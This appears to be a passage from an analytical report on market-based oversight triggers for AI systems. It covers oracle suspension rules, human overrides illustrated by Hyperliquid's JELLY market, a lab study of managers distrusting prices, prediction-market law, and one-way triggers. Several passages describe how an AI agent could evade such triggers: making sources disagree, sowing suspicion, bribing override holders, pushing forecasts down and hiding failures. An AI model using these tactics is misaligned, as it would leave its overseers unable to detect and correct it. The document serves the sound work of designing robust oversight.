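An overseer of AI could approve computing power or new users in small steps and inspect the results between them. This does not work for decisions that cannot be split into steps, such as publishing a model's weights, because a developer who published 5% of them would learn little about the danger of publishing the rest.

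### Suspending the trigger when sources disagree

ASAS-BridgeAMM stops when its internal price differs from an outside price by more than a set amount, such as 50%. Xiong and colleagues use a stricter limit, a 10% gap between the market price and its average. In their simulations, a set of defences that included this rule cut the price error from 55.56% to less than 5%. Because the attacks were also simulated, the result does not show how the rule would fare against someone who adapts to it. Neither limit would have caught the 2.85% error that led to $26 million of forced sales on Aave.

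Genuine bad news also makes sources disagree. In the earlier example of a true fall from $100 to $60, a 30-minute average sets off the trigger after just under 19 minutes. But the market price stays more than 10% below the average for 25 minutes, so a suspension rule like this one would delay a true alarm by another six minutes.

The designer must also decide whether the AI system keeps running during a suspension. If it does, an agent can suppress an alarm by making the sources disagree. If it stops, a rival can cause a halt in the same way. Liqwid, a lending program, leaves this judgement to people. Since March 2024, a single member of its core team has been able to halt activity within 5 to 15 minutes if an oracle fails.

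### Letting people overrule the trigger

Elem and Talmon collected 705 crypto losses between 2016 and 2026 and judged that emergency powers could have helped in 601 of them. Such powers were used in only 130. They could verify who acted and how quickly in 52 of these cases.

| Who held the power | Cases | Typical time to contain the loss | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people with keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
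| An appointed council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The table does not show that slower decisions work better, because different groups dealt with different emergencies, and in two of the five votes someone had already frozen the money. Elem and Talmon read the 88% as measuring recovery more than containment.

They compare the options by expected cost. For one type of incident, this is *S* + *p* × (*t* × *d* + *c*), where *S* is the cost of people's distrust of the power even when nobody uses it, *p* is the chance of an incident, *t* is the time to contain it in hours, *d* is the damage per hour and *c* is the disruption the intervention causes.

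Suppose *p* is 10% a year, *d* is $1 million an hour and *c* is $200,000. Without *S*, the expected cost is $70,000 a year if key holders act in 30 minutes, $145,000 if a council acts in 75 minutes and about $7.2 million if a vote takes three days. The council is the best choice if distrust of the key holders costs at least $75,000 a year more than distrust of the council. Elem and Talmon warn that nobody can measure these costs precisely. The formula also has no separate term for an AI agent deceiving or bribing an override holder.

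Override powers can also expire or be removed. When a thief attacked the exchange Balancer in November 2025, its team could pause the newer pools, but the period for pausing some older ones had expired. The lending program Maker, now called Sky, retired its emergency shutdown. Elem and Talmon attribute this to the risk that someone would trigger it maliciously and to the enormous effort of unwinding everything afterwards.

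### The JELLY market on Hyperliquid

Hyperliquid is an exchange for contracts that track cryptocurrency prices. On March 26, 2025, a trader there bet on a fall in an obscure token called JELLYJELLY, then drove its price up. Blockworks' *A perp too far* reports that the exchange's liquidation system passed the losing bet to a vault funded by its users, and that the vault's paper loss exceeded $10 million. The trader had a paper profit of $8.2 million at the time, according to FXStreet (2025).

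The validators who run Hyperliquid's network then voted to close the market. They settled every contract at $0.0095, the price at which the trader had opened the bet, and the vault ended with a profit of about $703,000. Traders who had bet on a rise lost their paper gains.

Lim's *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols* gives the closing price as $0.037555. The vault's bet covered 392 million tokens, so the choice of price was worth about $11 million to it. It would have lost about $10.3 million at the closing price.

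Critics objected that the people overruling the market had an interest in the result. Five validators belonging to the Hyper Foundation, which supports the exchange, held more than half the voting stake. The investment firm Galois Capital called the arrangement a "validator put", meaning the vault could keep its profits in normal times and expect a rescue from large losses. Gracy Chen, who runs the rival exchange Bitget, called the response "immature, unethical and unprofessional". Blockworks accepted that the intervention might have been necessary but not that it was neutral.

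The foundation later refunded traders who had bet on a rise, except those whose accounts it had flagged, as if the market had settled at $0.037555. Hyperliquid also limited how much of the vault's money could back failed bets, tied the total size of bets to a token's market value, and moved votes on closing markets onto the blockchain. It kept the override, but the new limits should make it necessary less often.

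The Sui blockchain handled a similar conflict of interest differently two months later. Validators froze $162 million stolen from the exchange Cetus, then held a vote on whether to recover it. The Sui Foundation abstained, and 90.9% of the stake voted in favour. An AI developer that loses revenue during a halt has a much larger interest in ending it, which is a good reason to give somebody else the override.

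### When people distrust an accurate price

An override also lets people reject a signal that is right. Choo and colleagues measured this in 14 laboratory sessions at the University of Exeter, with 14 markets in each. Eight traders bought and sold three assets, only one of which would pay out, and each trader knew of one that would not. Four managers then saw the prices and voted. Choosing the policy that matched the winning asset earned each manager 400 points, choosing a wrong policy lost each of them 400, and keeping the status quo earned each 100.

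In about half the markets, two traders earned more if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. Managers in seven sessions knew whether such manipulators were present. In the other seven, they knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators being present.

| | No manipulators, and managers knew | No manipulators, but managers were unsure | Manipulators, and managers knew | Manipulators, but managers were unsure |
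|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning asset had the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes that followed the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Managers chose the right policy | 93% | 76% | 59% | 43% |

The second column isolates the effect of suspicion. Prices were as reliable as in the first column, but the managers' votes were worth an average of 237 points, whereas following the highest price would have earned 374. Right decisions fell from 93% to 76%, just short of significance at the 5% level. Votes for the status quo rose from 2% to 13%, which was significant.

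When manipulators were present, the managers did worse than if they had ignored the market and always kept the status quo. Yet following the highest price would still have beaten the status quo on average. Managers could also have used the gap between prices to judge how reliable the market was. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it indicated the correct choice in 25 of 28 markets with manipulators.

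An agent could therefore weaken a market signal just by making people think it might be trading. The managers were students who decided within minutes, and an experienced overseer might do better. Elem and Talmon suggest that organisations publish their criteria for intervening before an emergency. For a market signal, the criteria could include how large a price gap must be before the overseer relies on it, so that the overseer does not decide on suspicion alone.

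### What surveillance and the law can reach

In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act prohibits deceptive trading schemes and deliberate price manipulation. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act covers prediction contracts on exchanges regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the SEC was also watching these markets for fraud and insider trading, partly because some contracts now depend on company earnings.

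The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits trades that give false signals about a financial instrument or hold its price at an artificial level. It also prohibits spreading false information online and supplying false data to a benchmark. A separate regulation on crypto-assets has similar rules. Prediction contracts may fall outside both regulations where a member state treats them as gambling.

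To prove price manipulation under American law, the authorities must show that somebody meant to create an artificial price, which could be difficult if a program learned to do so without instructions. The European ban on misleading trades does not require proof of intent. Both systems protect markets rather than oversight triggers, so someone who floods a sentiment index with fake opinions might break neither set of rules if nobody trades on that index.

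American enforcement in 2026 relied heavily on the exchanges. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) describes a team of 16 that received hundreds of automatic alerts daily before the November elections and sent at least two cases to the CFTC. The rival exchange Kalshi fined political candidates for betting on themselves and blocked dozens of campaign staff, although at least one evaded the block. NPR found that the CFTC had done little policing itself.

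The CFTC warned exchanges about contracts on whether a person will say certain words or attend an event, because these are especially easy to manipulate (Law360, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). It also adopted permanent reporting rules on November 23, 2026, including a requirement to identify traders, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (2026).

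Much of this effort targets insider trading, which creates a problem for oversight because an employee who knows that an AI agent has concealed a failure is both an insider and the trader best able to correct a false price. Haque (2026) argues in *Don't mention the rules* that the CFTC must redefine insider trading before it can police prediction markets well. A sponsor who wants a market to reveal concealed failures would need legal permission for employees to trade, or a safe way for them to report what they know directly.

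Deterrence is weakest where nobody checks who is trading. Polymarket's international exchange lets people trade anonymously, and Hyperliquid did not verify its customers' identities as of January 2026, according to *DeFi has earned a seat at the grown-ups table* (Roberts, 2026). Polymarket's head of investigations says her team has always identified possible suspects, but that covers only the cases the team noticed. Finding an account's owner also does not prove that the owner told an AI agent what to do.

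An owner who can be identified and fined has a reason to supervise an agent closely. The agent may not care about fines or prison, but it needs money, and an exchange or network can freeze an account without knowing whose it is. A survey cited by Elem and Talmon found active freezing functions on 16 of 166 blockchains. A freeze can also fail. In November 2025, Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the money escaped by a route the freeze did not cover.

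### Signals that can only add scrutiny

A designer can also choose whether a signal may only add scrutiny or may also reduce it. A one-way trigger can order an inspection or a halt, while a two-way trigger can also approve a system or excuse it from a check. The table's comparison of the two designs is inferred from evidence on manipulation, since nobody appears to have tested them against each other.

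| | Someone makes the signal look worse than the truth | Someone makes the signal look better than the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **One-way trigger** | False alarm: a needless inspection or halt, and lost time | No extra scrutiny, but the usual checks still take place |
| **Two-way trigger** | False alarm, with the same lost time | Bought approval: the system skips checks that might have caught the problem |

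McDonald's view of convertible bank bonds supports the one-way design. A bank that converts its debt needlessly can buy the shares back later, but a bank that fails to convert in a crisis may have no other way to raise capital. Similarly, a needless inspection is easier to correct than the release of a dangerous model.

False alarms could still become expensive. In the audit market described earlier, a rival who pushed the price from 2% to 11% would lose about $6,000 on average each time other traders corrected it. If every push set off a $50,000 inspection, a rival who pushed the price every day for a year could cause about $18 million of inspections while losing about $2.2 million. A cap on inspections would limit the expense but leave fewer for real alarms.

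Some triggers that seem only to add oversight can also remove it. The pause in Abaluck's proposal would end once the forecast of disaster fell, so someone who wanted to resume development could gain by pushing the forecast down. That tactic would fail if a forecast could start a pause but only an inspection could end it. An overseer can also lose the benefit of a one-way trigger by cutting routine inspections after months of reassuring readings, because the signal then reduces scrutiny even though no rule provides for that.
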